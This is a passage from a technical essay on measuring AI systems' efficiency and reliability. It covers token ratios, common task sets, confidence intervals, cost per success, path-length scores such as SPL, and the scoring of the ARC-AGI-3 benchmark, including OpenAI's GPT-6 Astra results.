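The mix of tasks can even reverse a finding. Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, studied 9,374 runs by 19 coding agents on the same 500 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bugs in open-source Python projects. For every agent, failed runs were longer than successful ones, by 14% to 112%. But on the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others didn't, successful runs averaged 44.0 steps and failed ones 39.6. Agents take more steps on hard tasks and also fail them more often, which makes failed runs longer on average across all tasks. The comparison within tasks is also flawed because it compares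 different agents, and the better agents may simply take more steps.

### Common task sets

The usual fix is to compare systems only on tasks that all of them solved. Alier Forment and colleagues' data show how much this can matter. They compared agents that reached GitHub through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools, with agents that used ordinary command-line programs. Completed runs used a median of 187,954 input tokens with MCP and 119,916 without, over 50% more with MCP, but they came from a different mix of models on each side. In the 13 cases where the same scaffold and model finished the task both ways, the median ratio of MCP tokens to command-line tokens was 0.93, slightly in MCP's favor. Those ratios ranged from 0.43 to 29, so they sensibly concluded that the comparison was inconclusive.

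*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) applies the repair to 500 SWE-bench tasks. All the models solved the same 230 tasks and failed the same 100. Their relative token use was similar on both sets, which is good evidence that some models are wordier than others and don't merely take on harder problems.

This repair discards the tasks on which systems differ most. Medium gets no credit for its 20 hard questions, so a common set can be used to measure efficiency but not how many tasks a system can solve. Dolan and Moré, in *Benchmarking Optimization Software with Performance Profiles*, made this objection about mathematical optimization software, where dropping every problem that some program failed biases the results against the most robust programs. The common set also shrinks as weaker systems are added. Only 29 of the 500 tasks were solved by all 19 of Mehtiyev and Assunção's agents.

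Dolan and Moré's alternative keeps every task. For each one, the evaluator divides a system's cost by the lowest cost of any system that solved it, and counts a failure as worse than any finite ratio. The performance profile gives the share of tasks that a system solves at a cost within a given factor of the lowest. In the example above, Medium is the cheapest solver on 80% of the questions. Small is the cheapest on none, and its share reaches 60% at a factor of 1.33 and stays there at larger factors. The profile thus shows that Medium is cheaper on the questions both systems solve, and that Small fails the other 40%.

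### When to use a geometric mean

Another way to compare two systems on shared tasks is to divide one's tokens by the other's on each task and average the results. An ordinary (arithmetic) mean of these ratios can make each system appear to use more tokens than the other. Suppose system A uses 100 tokens on one task and 1,000 on another, while B uses 400 and 500. The ratios of B's tokens to A's are 4 and 0.5, which average 2.25. The ratios of A's tokens to B's are 0.25 and 2, which average 1.125.

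Fleming and Wallace made this point about computer benchmarks in *How not to lie with statistics* (1986) and recommended the geometric mean for normalized results. The geometric mean of *n* ratios is the *n*th root of their product. B's geometric mean relative to A is √(4 × 0.5) = 1.41, and A's relative to B is 1 ÷ 1.41 = 0.71, so the comparison is the same whether A or B is the reference.

The geometric mean suits questions about typical proportions, where a doubling on a small task should count as much as a doubling on a large one. It doesn't predict the total bill, because B uses 41% more tokens than A by the geometric mean but used fewer in total (900 against 1,100). It also doesn't work for correct answers per token, because a single failed task has a ratio of zero, which makes the mean zero.

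### Splitting the ratio into its causes

Kaiser and colleagues' split of the ratio into completion, correctness and length, described in the previous section, is exact. It needs only data that an evaluator already has, even for closed models, and it counts a run as unfinished if the run reaches the token limit. The split reveals differences between four models that have nearly the same ratio on CogniLoad.

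| Model | Correct per 1,000 tokens | Runs that finish | Finished runs that are correct | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 0.059 | 100% | 46% | 7,792 |
| GLM-4.5-air | 0.059 | 94% | 63% | 9,935 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.053 | 100% | 21% | 3,949 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.052 | 77% | 97% | 14,416 |

Qwen3-1.7B answers fairly briefly and is usually wrong. Compared with it, Gemini 2.5 Pro finished 0.77 times as often, was right 4.6 times as often when it finished, and used 3.65 times as many tokens. Multiplying the first two figures and dividing by the third gives 0.97, so the differences almost cancel. Kaiser and colleagues take logarithms, which turns the product into a sum with contributions of −0.26, +1.53 and −1.29.

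Gemini's 77% depends partly on the test's limit of 32,768 tokens for question and answer together, which Kaiser and colleagues chose to fit the model with the smallest capacity. A higher limit might let Gemini finish more often, though its answers would also get longer.

They also split length itself by dividing each answer's tokens by the work its puzzle requires, which on CogniLoad is the number of conditions to check and updates to make. Which model looks wordier depends on the choice of average. The mean of the per-puzzle ratios is 29 tokens per unit of work for Qwen3-1.7B and 20 for o3, so Qwen looks wordier. Pooled over all puzzles, the figures are about 8 and 12, so o3 looks wordier. Both models use fewer tokens per unit of work on bigger puzzles, but the drop is much steeper for Qwen. Kaiser and colleagues define the coupling as the pooled figure divided by the mean of the ratios,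 which is 0.27 for Qwen and 0.60 for o3.

### Do the rankings carry over?

Kaiser and colleagues found that rankings by the ratio usually carry over between benchmarks better than rankings by accuracy. Their four benchmarks were CogniLoad, GSM8K (word problems), ProofWriter (deduction from stated rules) and ZebraLogic (grid puzzles with constraints). The table shows how closely the order of the 14 models on one benchmark matched their order on another, where 1 would mean identical orders.

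| Pair of benchmarks | Correlation of ratio rankings | Correlation of accuracy rankings |
|---|---|---|
| CogniLoad and GSM8K | 0.88 | 0.59 |
| CogniLoad and ProofWriter | 0.71 | 0.33 |
| CogniLoad and ZebraLogic | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| GSM8K and ProofWriter | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| GSM8K and ZebraLogic | 0.42 | 0.78 |
| ProofWriter and ZebraLogic | 0.58 | 0.29 |

The ratio rankings carried over between tests better than the accuracy rankings in five of the six pairs. An evaluator who has run only one of these tests therefore usually learns more about a model's place on the next from its ratio than from its accuracy. This is useful, but fourteen models is a small sample, and the 95% interval for the ratio's correlation between CogniLoad and ZebraLogic runs from −0.10 to 0.94. The models' tokens per unit of work carried over even better than the ratio, with a median correlation of 0.73 against 0.64, which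 is further evidence that the stable trait is mostly wordiness.

### Intervals for a ratio

The numerator and denominator of a pooled ratio are both estimated from a sample of tasks, and the token estimate is often the noisier of the two. The same agent's cost on a single task can vary by up to 30 times between runs, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *DigDig* (2026).

Suppose Medium answered 100 questions, using an average of 1,000 tokens with a standard deviation of 1,500 because a few answers were very long. The standard error is then 5% of the accuracy and 15% of the average token count. Treating the token average as exact gives the ratio of 0.8 a 95% interval of 0.72 to 0.88. Including both errors widens the interval to about 0.55 to 1.05 if they are independent. It is even wider if wrong answers tend to be longer, as they were for most of Kaiser and colleagues' models.

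Franz (2007), in *Ratios*, a guide written for psychologists and neuroscientists, compares the methods for finding such intervals. The one that treats the denominator as exact can be badly overconfident. So can the mean of per-item ratios, and more data can make it worse, because the interval narrows around a biased value. Fieller's method, from 1940, stayed close to the promised 95% throughout Franz's simulations. It tests every candidate value *r* for the ratio with this statistic:

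*T* = (average score − *r* × average tokens) ÷ (standard error of that difference)

If *r* is the true ratio, the difference should be zero apart from noise. The interval contains every *r* for which *T* is between about −2 and 2. For Medium, it runs from 0.61 to 1.15. It extends further above 0.8 than below it because overestimating the token average distorts the ratio more than underestimating it by the same amount.

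The bootstrap needs less algebra. The evaluator draws 100 tasks at random from the 100, allowing repeats, keeps each task's score and tokens together, and computes the pooled ratio. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. *Shortening agent skills leaves LLM agent cost unchanged* (2026) used 10,000 resamples of its 40 tasks. It ran each task three times per condition but resampled tasks, not runs, because three runs of one task give little information about other tasks. To compare two conditions, it first took the difference on each task, so that a hard task affected both conditions equally.

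Franz considers the ordinary bootstrap safe when the standard error of the denominator is less than a third of its value. Medium's is 15%, and average token counts usually meet the condition too. Problems arise when the denominator is a difference, as in the extra cost of one system divided by its extra correct answers. If two systems score almost the same, the denominator may be close to zero or have the wrong sign, and Fieller's interval can then extend to infinity, meaning that the data are too imprecise to bound the ratio. Medical researchers have the same problem when they compare treatments, and *Confidence intervals for cost-effectiveness ratios* applies Fieller's method to trials with yes-or-no outcomes, which are the same kind of data as solved and unsolved tasks.

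## Cost per success

Cost per success is the total spending on all attempts, including failed ones, divided by the number of successes. *When Success Rates Mislead*, an article by Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities, describes a model that solved a cryptography challenge in 1.7% of its runs. A run cost $3.81 on average, so each success cost about $224. Many criminals could afford that price, even though the success rate makes the model look nearly useless.

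The general formula takes one step of algebra. Suppose each attempt costs *C* on average and succeeds with probability *R*, whatever happened on earlier attempts. Let *N* be the expected number of attempts up to the first success. The user always makes one attempt, and with probability 1 − *R* it fails and the user is back at the start:

*N* = 1 + (1 − *R*) × *N*

This gives *N* = 1/*R*, so the expected cost is *C*/*R*. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) calls this quantity the cost-of-pass. It is infinite for a system that never succeeds.

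On a single task, *C*/*R* is the reciprocal of accuracy per token, so it ranks systems in the same order. The four invented systems use 4, 333, 1,250 and 10,870 tokens per success, and Guesser still comes first. *C*/*R* is useful because it is a price that a user can compare with others, such as an expert's fee. The price is realistic only if attempts are independent, the user can recognize a success, failures do no harm and delay doesn't matter.

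### Retrying the same task

Even when attempts are independent, 1/*R* is only the average number of attempts needed for a success. When *R* is small, about 37% of users will still have no success after 1/*R* attempts. Erol and colleagues acknowledge that two systems with the same cost per success can carry quite different risks.

A bigger problem is that *R* differs between tasks. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) measured success rates problem by problem and reported a long tail of problems that a model almost never solves. Suppose a system succeeds 90% of the time on half the tasks and 10% on the rest. Its average success rate is 50%, which suggests two attempts per success. Solving every task takes an average of 1.1 attempts on each easy task and ten on each hard one, or 5.6 per task overall.

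Medium's score of 80% could mean that it has an 80% chance of answering each question correctly, or that it always answers the same 80 questions correctly and always fails the other 20. Its cost per success is 1,250 tokens either way, but in the second case retrying a failed question never works. Total spending divided by total successes is the right figure for someone who can drop a failed task and move on to another, such as a criminal with many possible targets. It is too low for someone who needs one particular task done, because the model may fail that task every time.

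### The cost of checking

A user who retries until an answer is right has to check each attempt. If each check costs *k*, the cost per success becomes (*C* + *k*)/*R*. The table shows this cost in tokens for the four systems.

| System (invented) | Free checking | 1,000 tokens per check | 10,000 tokens per check | 100,000 tokens per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesser | **4** | 4,004 | 40,004 | 400,004 |
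| Small | 333 | **2,000** | 17,000 | 167,000 |
| Medium | 1,250 | 2,500 | **13,750** | 126,250 |
| Large | 10,870 | 11,957 | 21,739 | **119,565** |

Guesser has the lowest cost per success until a check costs the equivalent of about 140 tokens. Medium overtakes Small at 2,200 tokens, and Large overtakes Medium at 59,000. At $40 per million tokens, 59,000 tokens cost $2.36, which a reviewer paid $50 an hour earns in under three minutes.

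Checking professional work takes much longer. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) had models produce documents, such as reports and spreadsheets, that take a professional about seven hours on average. Reviewing one took an expert 109 minutes and cost $86. The price of the tokens hardly matters next to that, so ranking systems by cost per success is almost the same as ranking them by accuracy.

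Few people would pay for many such reviews in a row, so a more natural plan is to check one draft and do the job by hand if it fails. If half the drafts pass, the expert spends 109 minutes on the review and an average of 210 redoing the work. The total is 319 minutes instead of 420, which makes the expert about 1.3 times as fast. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) contrasts OpenAI's announcement of GDPval, which described models as "roughly 100x faster and 100x cheaper" than experts, with the GDPval paper's own estimate that GPT-5 gives a speedup of 1.12 to 1.39 times once an expert reviews the output and redoes what fails.

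Reviewers also make mistakes. If a reviewer accepts one in ten wrong answers, someone using Guesser ends up with a wrong answer 23% of the time, against 0.9% for Large. The cost per success doesn't change, because the system makes the same number of attempts for each right answer, but the user doesn't know which accepted answers are wrong. In an experiment by Lijo, an AI reviewer checked AI-written briefs against company filings. When the prompt understated the drafter's error rate by a factor of ten, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in a brief. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when the prompt gave the true rate.

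Some systems are easier to check than others. *The Checking Problem* (2026), on AI in regulated firms, found that all of a tool's output needed review when it gave no indication of confidence. Requiring citations and stated confidence cut the share needing review to 49%. A cost per success based on tokens alone leaves out this saving.

### Failures that do harm

On average, (1 − *R*)/*R* failures precede each success, so if each failure causes a loss of *h*, the loss per success is *h* × (1 − *R*)/*R*. Adding the cost of the attempts, *C*/*R*, gives a total of (*C* + *h*)/*R* − *h*. This is the formula for checking, minus an *h* that is the same for every system. A loss of 10,000 tokens per failure therefore ranks the four systems in the same order as a 10,000-token check, with Medium first.

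Some losses can't be captured by adding a fixed cost for each failure. Irregular's argument for the metric mainly concerns an attacker with many targets who can fail cheaply and try again. An attacker targeting one well-defended system may have only one attempt, because a failure can alert the defenders and close that route. Irregular notes that for this attacker, the chance of success within a few attempts can matter more than the price. METR similarly notes that raising reliability from 95% to 100% can be worth far more than raising it from 40% to 45%. Yet the first improvement lowers cost per success by only 5%, while the second lowers it by 11%.

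### Waiting

When attempts run one after another, the expected time to a success grows with 1/*R*, just as the cost does. Some evaluators report this time separately. *SkillJuror* (2026), which compares ways of organizing written instructions for coding agents, divides both the total minutes and the total dollars of all attempts by the number of passes.

A user in a hurry can run several attempts at once, but this uses more tokens. If Small's attempts are independent and each has a 60% chance of success, four parallel attempts use 800 tokens and include at least one right answer 97% of the time. Making up to four attempts in sequence and stopping at the first success gives the same 97% but uses only 325 tokens on average, 475 fewer.

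### Models against human experts

Erol and colleagues used cost per success to ask where models had become cheaper than people. For each problem they took the model's cost per success or a human expert's fee, whichever was lower, and averaged these over a dataset. They call the lowest price for a problem, from any model or the expert, the frontier cost-of-pass. It is always finite because they assume a qualified expert always succeeds. They estimated the fees from hourly rates and typical working times, so 35 minutes of a scientist's time at $100 an hour comes to $58.

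The evaluation covered ten models released between May 2024 and January 2025, each run eight times on up to 128 problems per dataset. For each model family, the table shows the lowest average cost that any single model reached with the expert as a fallback. Lightweight models are those that cost less than $1 per million tokens.

| Dataset | Expert alone | Lightweight | Large | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
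| Two-digit addition | $0.02 | $0.00005 | $0.0007 | $0.0011 |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | $3.50 | $0.16 | $0.14 | $0.11 |
| BBQ (questions testing social bias) | $0.10 | $0.0074 | $0.0062 | $0.011 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | $58 | $18.58 | $10.43 | $8.07 |
| MATH-500 (contest mathematics) | $12 | $1.31 | $0.96 | $0.21 |
| AIME 2024 (harder contest mathematics) | $20 | $10.67 | $8.67 | $2.03 |

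Erol and colleagues conclude that lightweight models suit basic arithmetic, large models suit questions that depend on knowledge, and reasoning models suit hard mathematics. The table doesn't fully fit this pattern, since a reasoning model also had the lowest price on GSM8K and GPQA Diamond. As new models came out between May 2024 and February 2025, the frontier cost halved about every 2.6 months on MATH-500 and every 7.1 months on AIME.

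Most of the money on the hard datasets goes to the expert. OpenAI's o3-mini had the lowest price on AIME, $2.03, but its attempts cost only about two cents each. Nearly all of the price is therefore expert fees, which implies that o3-mini failed all eight attempts on about three of the 30 problems. The price depends mostly on the number of unsolved problems and the expert's wage. When Erol and colleagues substituted Indian wages, the AIME fee dropped from $20 to $4.55, and o1 fell from second place to fourth because its higher success rate was no longer worth its price.

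The prices also leave out the cost of checking answers, as Erol and colleagues acknowledge. If a model solves a GPQA question once in eight attempts, its price per success is the cost of eight attempts, usually a few cents or dollars. But somebody has to pick out the right answer, and on questions this hard that may take an expert nearly as long as solving the problem. Leaving out checking also favors guessing. A small model told to answer GPQA questions at random came out at $0.0002 per success, far below every model that tried to solve them.

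### Voting and self-refinement

Erol and colleagues then tested whether common ways of spending more tokens per question are worth the added cost. In majority voting, a model answers several times and its most frequent answer is used. In self-refinement, a model criticizes and revises its own answer. They applied each technique to the lightweight and large models and measured how much the frontier cost fell.

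| Technique | Two-digit addition | GSM8K | BBQ | GPQA Diamond | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting, 3 or 4 votes | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Self-refinement | 0% | 0% | 6.7% | 24.9% | 0% | 0% |
| TALE-EP | 1.5% | 66.6% | 24.5% | 50% | 0.2% | 16.6% |

TALE-EP, in which the model first estimates how many tokens it needs, did best because it can make answers shorter.

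The zeros for majority voting were predictable without an experiment, because voting cannot lower the cost per success. A vote among *k* answers costs *k* times as much as one answer. The winner can be right only if at least one of the *k* answers is right, which has a probability of at most *k* × *R*. Voting therefore multiplies the cost by *k* and the success rate by at most *k*. Only sampling noise or a discount on repeated input could produce a gain.

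Voting is useful when checking an answer takes many tokens, but cost per success leaves those tokens out. Suppose Small has a 60% chance of answering each question correctly and each check uses 10,000 tokens. A vote among three answers is right at least 64.8% of the time and uses 600 tokens plus the check. That comes to at most 16,358 tokens per success, compared with 17,000 for single answers. If checking used no tokens, the vote could use up to 926 tokens per success, compared with 333 for single answers.

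### Newer models

The models and dollar figures in that study are now old, but evaluators still use the measure. *Taming Scylla* (2026) applied it to seven setups of a coding agent in a trial run. Every setup passed, so the cost per success was just the cost of a run, which ranged from $0.065 to $0.247. The most expensive setup also had the lowest quality score.

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 507 office jobs, such as processing refunds and updating insurance claims, with 20 attempts per model at each job. MiniMax-M2.5 had by far the smallest total bill, at $59, but it succeeded only 19 times in 10,140 attempts, so each success cost $3.13. Sixteen of the other 17 models cost less per success, and GPT-5.6-sol cost the least, at $0.127.

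Retrying is risky in this kind of work because a failed attempt may already have changed a customer's record. Li and colleagues therefore also divided each model's total cost by the number of tasks it solved on every one of its 20 attempts.

| Model | Successful attempts | Cost per success | Tasks solved 20 times out of 20 | Total cost per such task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 61.9% | $0.127 | 82 | $9.76 |
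| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | $0.131 | 128 | $6.80 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | $0.291 | 231 | $7.45 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | $0.475 | 241 | $13.30 |

GPT-6 Astra succeeded less often overall than GPT-5.6-sol and cost more than twice as much per success, but the number of tasks it solved on every attempt was nearly three times as high. It ranks eighth by cost per success and second by cost per task solved on every attempt. The second ranking would matter more to a firm that can't undo mistakes, though its dollar amounts depend on the choice of 20 attempts. Neither measure includes the cost of checking results or repairing damage from failures.

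### Cost per success at different budgets

An agent's cost per success also depends on the token limit on each run. For example, an invented agent makes one run at each of 100 hard tasks. It solves two tasks after exactly 1 million tokens, eight after 2 million, 15 after 5 million, five after 10 million and eight after 50 million. It never solves the other 62. A run ends when it succeeds or reaches the limit.

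| Limit per run | Tasks solved | Total tokens | Tokens per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2 | 100 million | 50 million |
| 2 million | 10 | 198 million | 19.8 million |
| 5 million | 25 | 468 million | 18.7 million |
| 10 million | 30 | 843 million | 28.1 million |
| 50 million | 38 | 3,643 million | 95.9 million |

With a small token limit, the agent uses tokens on every task and finishes hardly any. Raising the limit from 2 million to 5 million adds 15 successes at 18 million tokens each. That is less than the average tokens per success at the 2 million limit, so the average falls. Raising the limit from 5 million to 10 million adds only five more successes, at 75 million tokens each, and the average rises because most of the extra tokens go to runs that will never succeed.

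AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports curves of this shape from tests by AISI and Irregular on difficult hacking challenges. AISI attributes the rise at large budgets to runs in which the model has already made a fatal error, followed a dead end or met a problem it can't solve. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes such a case, in which one model reached the limit of 2.5 million tokens on about 81% of the tasks it failed in Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. Doubling the limit barely helped, so it would have raised the cost per success.

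Stopping at the minimum is a good rule for someone who has many tasks and can abandon any of them. In the example, stopping every run at 5 million tokens gives the most successes for the money. The minimum also gives a fairer estimate of what an attack costs. An evaluator who tested only at 50 million tokens would report a cost per success five times higher than an attacker would pay by stopping earlier.

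AISI goes further and suggests that the minimum "can maximise capability estimation without overspending". That seems wrong given AISI's own results. Success rates kept rising with budget, and about 8% of its tasks were solved only when it raised the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens. In the example, the limit with the lowest cost per success is 5 million tokens, but 13 of the 38 tasks the agent can solve have an infinite cost per success at that limit, because the agent never solves them there however often it tries. Each task has its own minimum, and the minimum for a whole set of tasks mostly reflects the easier ones.

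Even when no run solves a task, the amount spent gives some information about its cost per success. Irregular recommends reporting how much the evaluator spent before giving up, since failing after $10,000 is much more informative than failing after $2. By a standard statistical rule, if *n* independent attempts all fail, the success rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, so the cost per success is above about a third of the total spending. That lower bound is roughly $3,300 after spending $10,000 and 67 cents after spending $2.

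## Success per step

Tokens and dollars measure an agent's computation, but in many tasks its actions also take time or wear out equipment. A robot that takes a detour adds wear to its motors, and a laboratory agent that needs 50 experiments to find a compound takes longer than one that needs five, however little computation either uses. Evaluators of such agents often count steps.

Dividing successes by steps would reward quick guesses, as accuracy per token does. The metrics in use therefore compare an agent's steps with a reference for the same task, such as the fewest steps needed to complete it.

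### Path length in robot navigation

The best-known metric of this kind comes from research on robots that find their way through buildings. Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, recommended success weighted by path length, or SPL, as the field's main measure:

SPL = average over all episodes of *S* × *ℓ* ÷ max(*p*, *ℓ*)

An episode is one trip. *S* is 1 if the agent succeeded and 0 if it failed, *ℓ* is the length of the shortest route to the goal, and *p* is the length of the route the agent took. An agent that always succeeds but travels twice as far as necessary has an SPL of 0.5, as does an agent that succeeds half the time and takes the shortest route when it does.

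A failure scores zero because *S* is zero, even if the agent ended up close to the goal. Anderson and colleagues also required the agent to declare that it had finished, because they wanted to test whether it understood where it was. An agent that reaches the goal but doesn't notice and keeps moving has therefore failed. By default, the agent must stop within twice its own body width of the goal.

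These rules remove the reward for guessing. An agent that stops immediately scores zero, and no success counts for more than 1, however short it was. The same formula could be applied to tokens, with the fewest tokens used in any solution replacing the shortest route. The invented system X would then score 0.50, and Y, which solved twice as many questions, would score 0.51. The plain mean of ratios put X ahead by 25 to 1.

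SPL still contains an exchange rate between success and distance that few users would deliberately choose. A delivery robot that always arrives but takes a route twice as long as necessary scores the same as one that takes the shortest route but delivers only half its parcels. SPL also ignores the length of failed trips, so an agent that searches for an hour and fails scores the same as one that gives up immediately.

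*ObjectNav Revisited* (2020) points out that all-or-nothing success makes average SPL noisy. If an agent succeeds in half its episodes, always by the shortest route, every episode scores 1 or 0, and the standard error after 100 episodes is 0.05. The same detour also lowers the score more on a short route. Two extra meters cut the score to 0.5 on a two-meter trip but only to 0.91 on a twenty-meter one, so SPL isn't comparable between datasets with different route lengths.

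Another complaint is that distance is a poor measure of effort. *Success Weighted by Completion Time* (2021) notes that the shortest route can be slower than a longer one with gentler turns, and that pausing or turning on the spot adds no distance. It proposes measuring time instead. *ObjectNav Revisited* notes that counting only distance has some merit, since it lets researchers compare robots that have different sets of actions.

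SoftSPL, a variant of SPL, gives failed attempts partial credit by replacing *S* with the agent's progress toward the goal (*Teledrive*, 2024). A robot that travels 19 meters of a 20-meter route and stops there scores 0.95 instead of zero. This makes the average less noisy, but a robot that never reaches the goal can get a nearly perfect score.

Despite these complaints, *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026) still calls SPL a key metric. It lists SPL beside plain success rate, distance traveled and the share of trips on which the agent came close enough to the goal at any moment. If that share is much higher than the success rate, the agent has trouble deciding when to stop.

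### How ARC-AGI-3 scores a game

ARC Prize adapted SPL for ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small video games that it released in March 2026. Each game shows a 64-by-64 grid of colored cells, and the player can press a few keys, click on a cell or sometimes undo a move. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The first level is easy, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

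The scoring compares the number of actions an AI needs with the number a person needs, both on their first attempt. The shortest possible solution would be an unfair reference because it assumes the player already knows the rules. A newcomer needs some actions to learn them, and the benchmark is meant to measure how many.

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* defines an action as a turn in which the agent submits a move or command that affects the game. Reasoning, tool calls and retries inside the model don't count. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026), a study of coding agents on the public games, reports that restarting a level does count.

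ARC Prize sets the human baseline for each level separately. About ten members of the public try each game, and ARC Prize ranks those who completed the level by their number of actions. The baseline is the median, or the slower of the two middle players when their number is even. The level score is then:

level score = (human baseline ÷ AI's actions)², up to a maximum of 1.15

An AI that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. The technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), explains that the ratio is squared because a plain ratio would give 50% to an agent that took twice as many actions, which would not separate near-human play from clearly worse play. The report's equation applies the 1.15 limit before squaring, which would allow a level score of 1.32, but its text and the scoring documentation both give 1.15 as the maximum.

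A game's score is the average of its level scores, weighted by level number, so level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2 and so on. An invented game with five levels shows the arithmetic, although the public games have six to ten.

| Level | Human baseline | AI's actions | Level score | Weight | Score × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8 | 1.15 (1.56 before the cap) | 1 | 1.15 |
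| 2 | 20 | 25 | 0.64 | 2 | 1.28 |
| 3 | 30 | 30 | 1.00 | 3 | 3.00 |
| 4 | 40 | 80 | 0.25 | 4 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 50 | Not completed | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 6.43, and dividing by the total weight of 15 gives a game score of 42.9%. The AI's actions on level 5, which it failed, do not affect the score.

A further rule limits the score of an unfinished game to the weighted share of levels completed, here 10/15 or 66.7%. The limit doesn't affect this AI, but an AI that beat the humans comfortably on all four levels would get 66.7% instead of 76.7%. The benchmark score is the plain average over all games.

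ARC Prize also stops an agent that uses five times the human number of actions on a level, because long runs are expensive. This can greatly reduce an agent's score, since it has to complete each level before it can play the next. *ARC-AGI-3* calls the effect on scores negligible because a level completed more slowly than that would earn less than 4% anyway, but this is true only of the level itself. Suppose an AI matches the human baseline on every level of the invented game except level 2, where it needs 120 actions to work out a rule. It would score 87% without the limit but 6.7% with it, because the game would end after 100 actions on level 2.

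The weights and the limit on unfinished games correct a weakness in an early version of the scoring method. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) reports the results of a trial competition scored with that version. One agent completed 12 levels by exploring semi-randomly for 278,158 actions and scored 3.64%. Another completed a single level in 79 actions and scored 3.70%. Under the current method, an agent that completed only the first level of a six-level game would get at most 4.8% for that game, however few actions it took.

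### The launch criticism and the revision

When ARC Prize released the benchmark, it said that humans could solve all of the games while the best AI systems scored below 1%. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* said the two figures weren't on the same scale. The human figure meant that at least two people had solved each game. The AI figure was the squared ratio, with the second-best of about ten players as the baseline at the time. Other critics made the same objections, and some also complained that the metric didn't count an AI's internal reasoning.

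*Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains why ARC Prize changed two scoring rules in April 2026. ARC Prize moved the baseline from the second-best player to the median because, in at least one level, an unlucky early choice made it impossible to finish in the minimum number of actions. It also raised the maximum level score from 100% to 115%, because under the old maximum a player far ahead of the baseline on every level but one could not reach 100% overall. The changes raised scores by about half a percentage point.

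The new maximum does what ARC Prize intended. If an AI earns the maximum on the first four levels of the invented game and 0.64 on the last, its game score is 98% under the new rule and 88% under the old one. But an AI can now score 100% without matching the human baseline on every level, contrary to what ARC Prize says. If it earns the maximum on the first four levels, it can use about 20% more actions than the baseline on level 5 and still score 100%.

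The new baseline only partly addresses the first complaint. Suppose five people complete a level in 30, 40, 50, 60 and 80 actions. The baseline rises from 40 to 50, and an AI that takes 50 actions now gets 100% instead of 64%. But if only two or three people complete a level, the median player is the second-best player, and the baseline stays the same. Five of the 25 public games had only two or three finishers, so in those games the baseline for the last level, which has the largest weight, is the same as before.

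The baseline also leaves out testers who got stuck. Human testers made 342 first attempts at the public games and solved the whole game in 145 of them (42%), so a typical tester would score well below 100% on the scale used for AI. Comparing an AI with only the people who succeeded is reasonable, but it sets a higher standard than "humans score 100%" suggests.

ARC Prize kept the square, but scores at launch were low mainly because models completed very few levels. An agent has to stop at five times the human number of actions, so no completed level can have a ratio below 0.2, and removing the square would multiply a score by at most five. The highest launch score in the revised technical report, 0.50% for Claude Opus 4.6, would have become at most 2.5%.

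Reasoning still isn't counted either. ARC Prize addresses this by showing the cost of each run on the other axis of its leaderboard, but that cost doesn't affect the score.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made the launch scores history within six months. ARC Prize ran the model on the 55 semi-private games, which it uses to test models through their developers' interfaces, and tried every reasoning effort in two scaffolds. The standard scaffold gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model has to write down whatever it wants to remember for the next move. The provider adapter keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long conversations, using features that OpenAI offers to any customer. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results:

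| Reasoning effort | Standard: score | Standard: cost | Adapter: score | Adapter: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Max | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

Runs with more reasoning usually cost less. With the adapter, the cost fell at every increase in effort, by 26% in total. In the standard scaffold, the run at max effort cost about half as much as the run with no reasoning and scored 27 points more. This is probably because every action requires another request to the model, so a model that thinks longer before a move can finish a level in fewer moves and save more on requests than it spends on the extra thinking. The exception was low effort in the standard scaffold,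 which had the lowest score of all at a middling cost. Perhaps it got stuck early in many games and reached the action limit.

The scaffold affected Astra's score more than the effort level did. With no reasoning, Astra scored 34 points more in the adapter than it did at max effort in the standard scaffold. On the 167 combinations of game and effort level that it solved in both scaffolds, it used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a similar finding for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, when it could keep its reasoning and condense its history.

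It is easy to compare scores from different scaffolds by mistake. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave the model's score as 99.9%, and news reports compared it with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW, which had published this comparison itself, points out in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that Sol's figure came from the standard scaffold, where Astra scored 62.7%. An eightfold improvement in the same scaffold is still very large.

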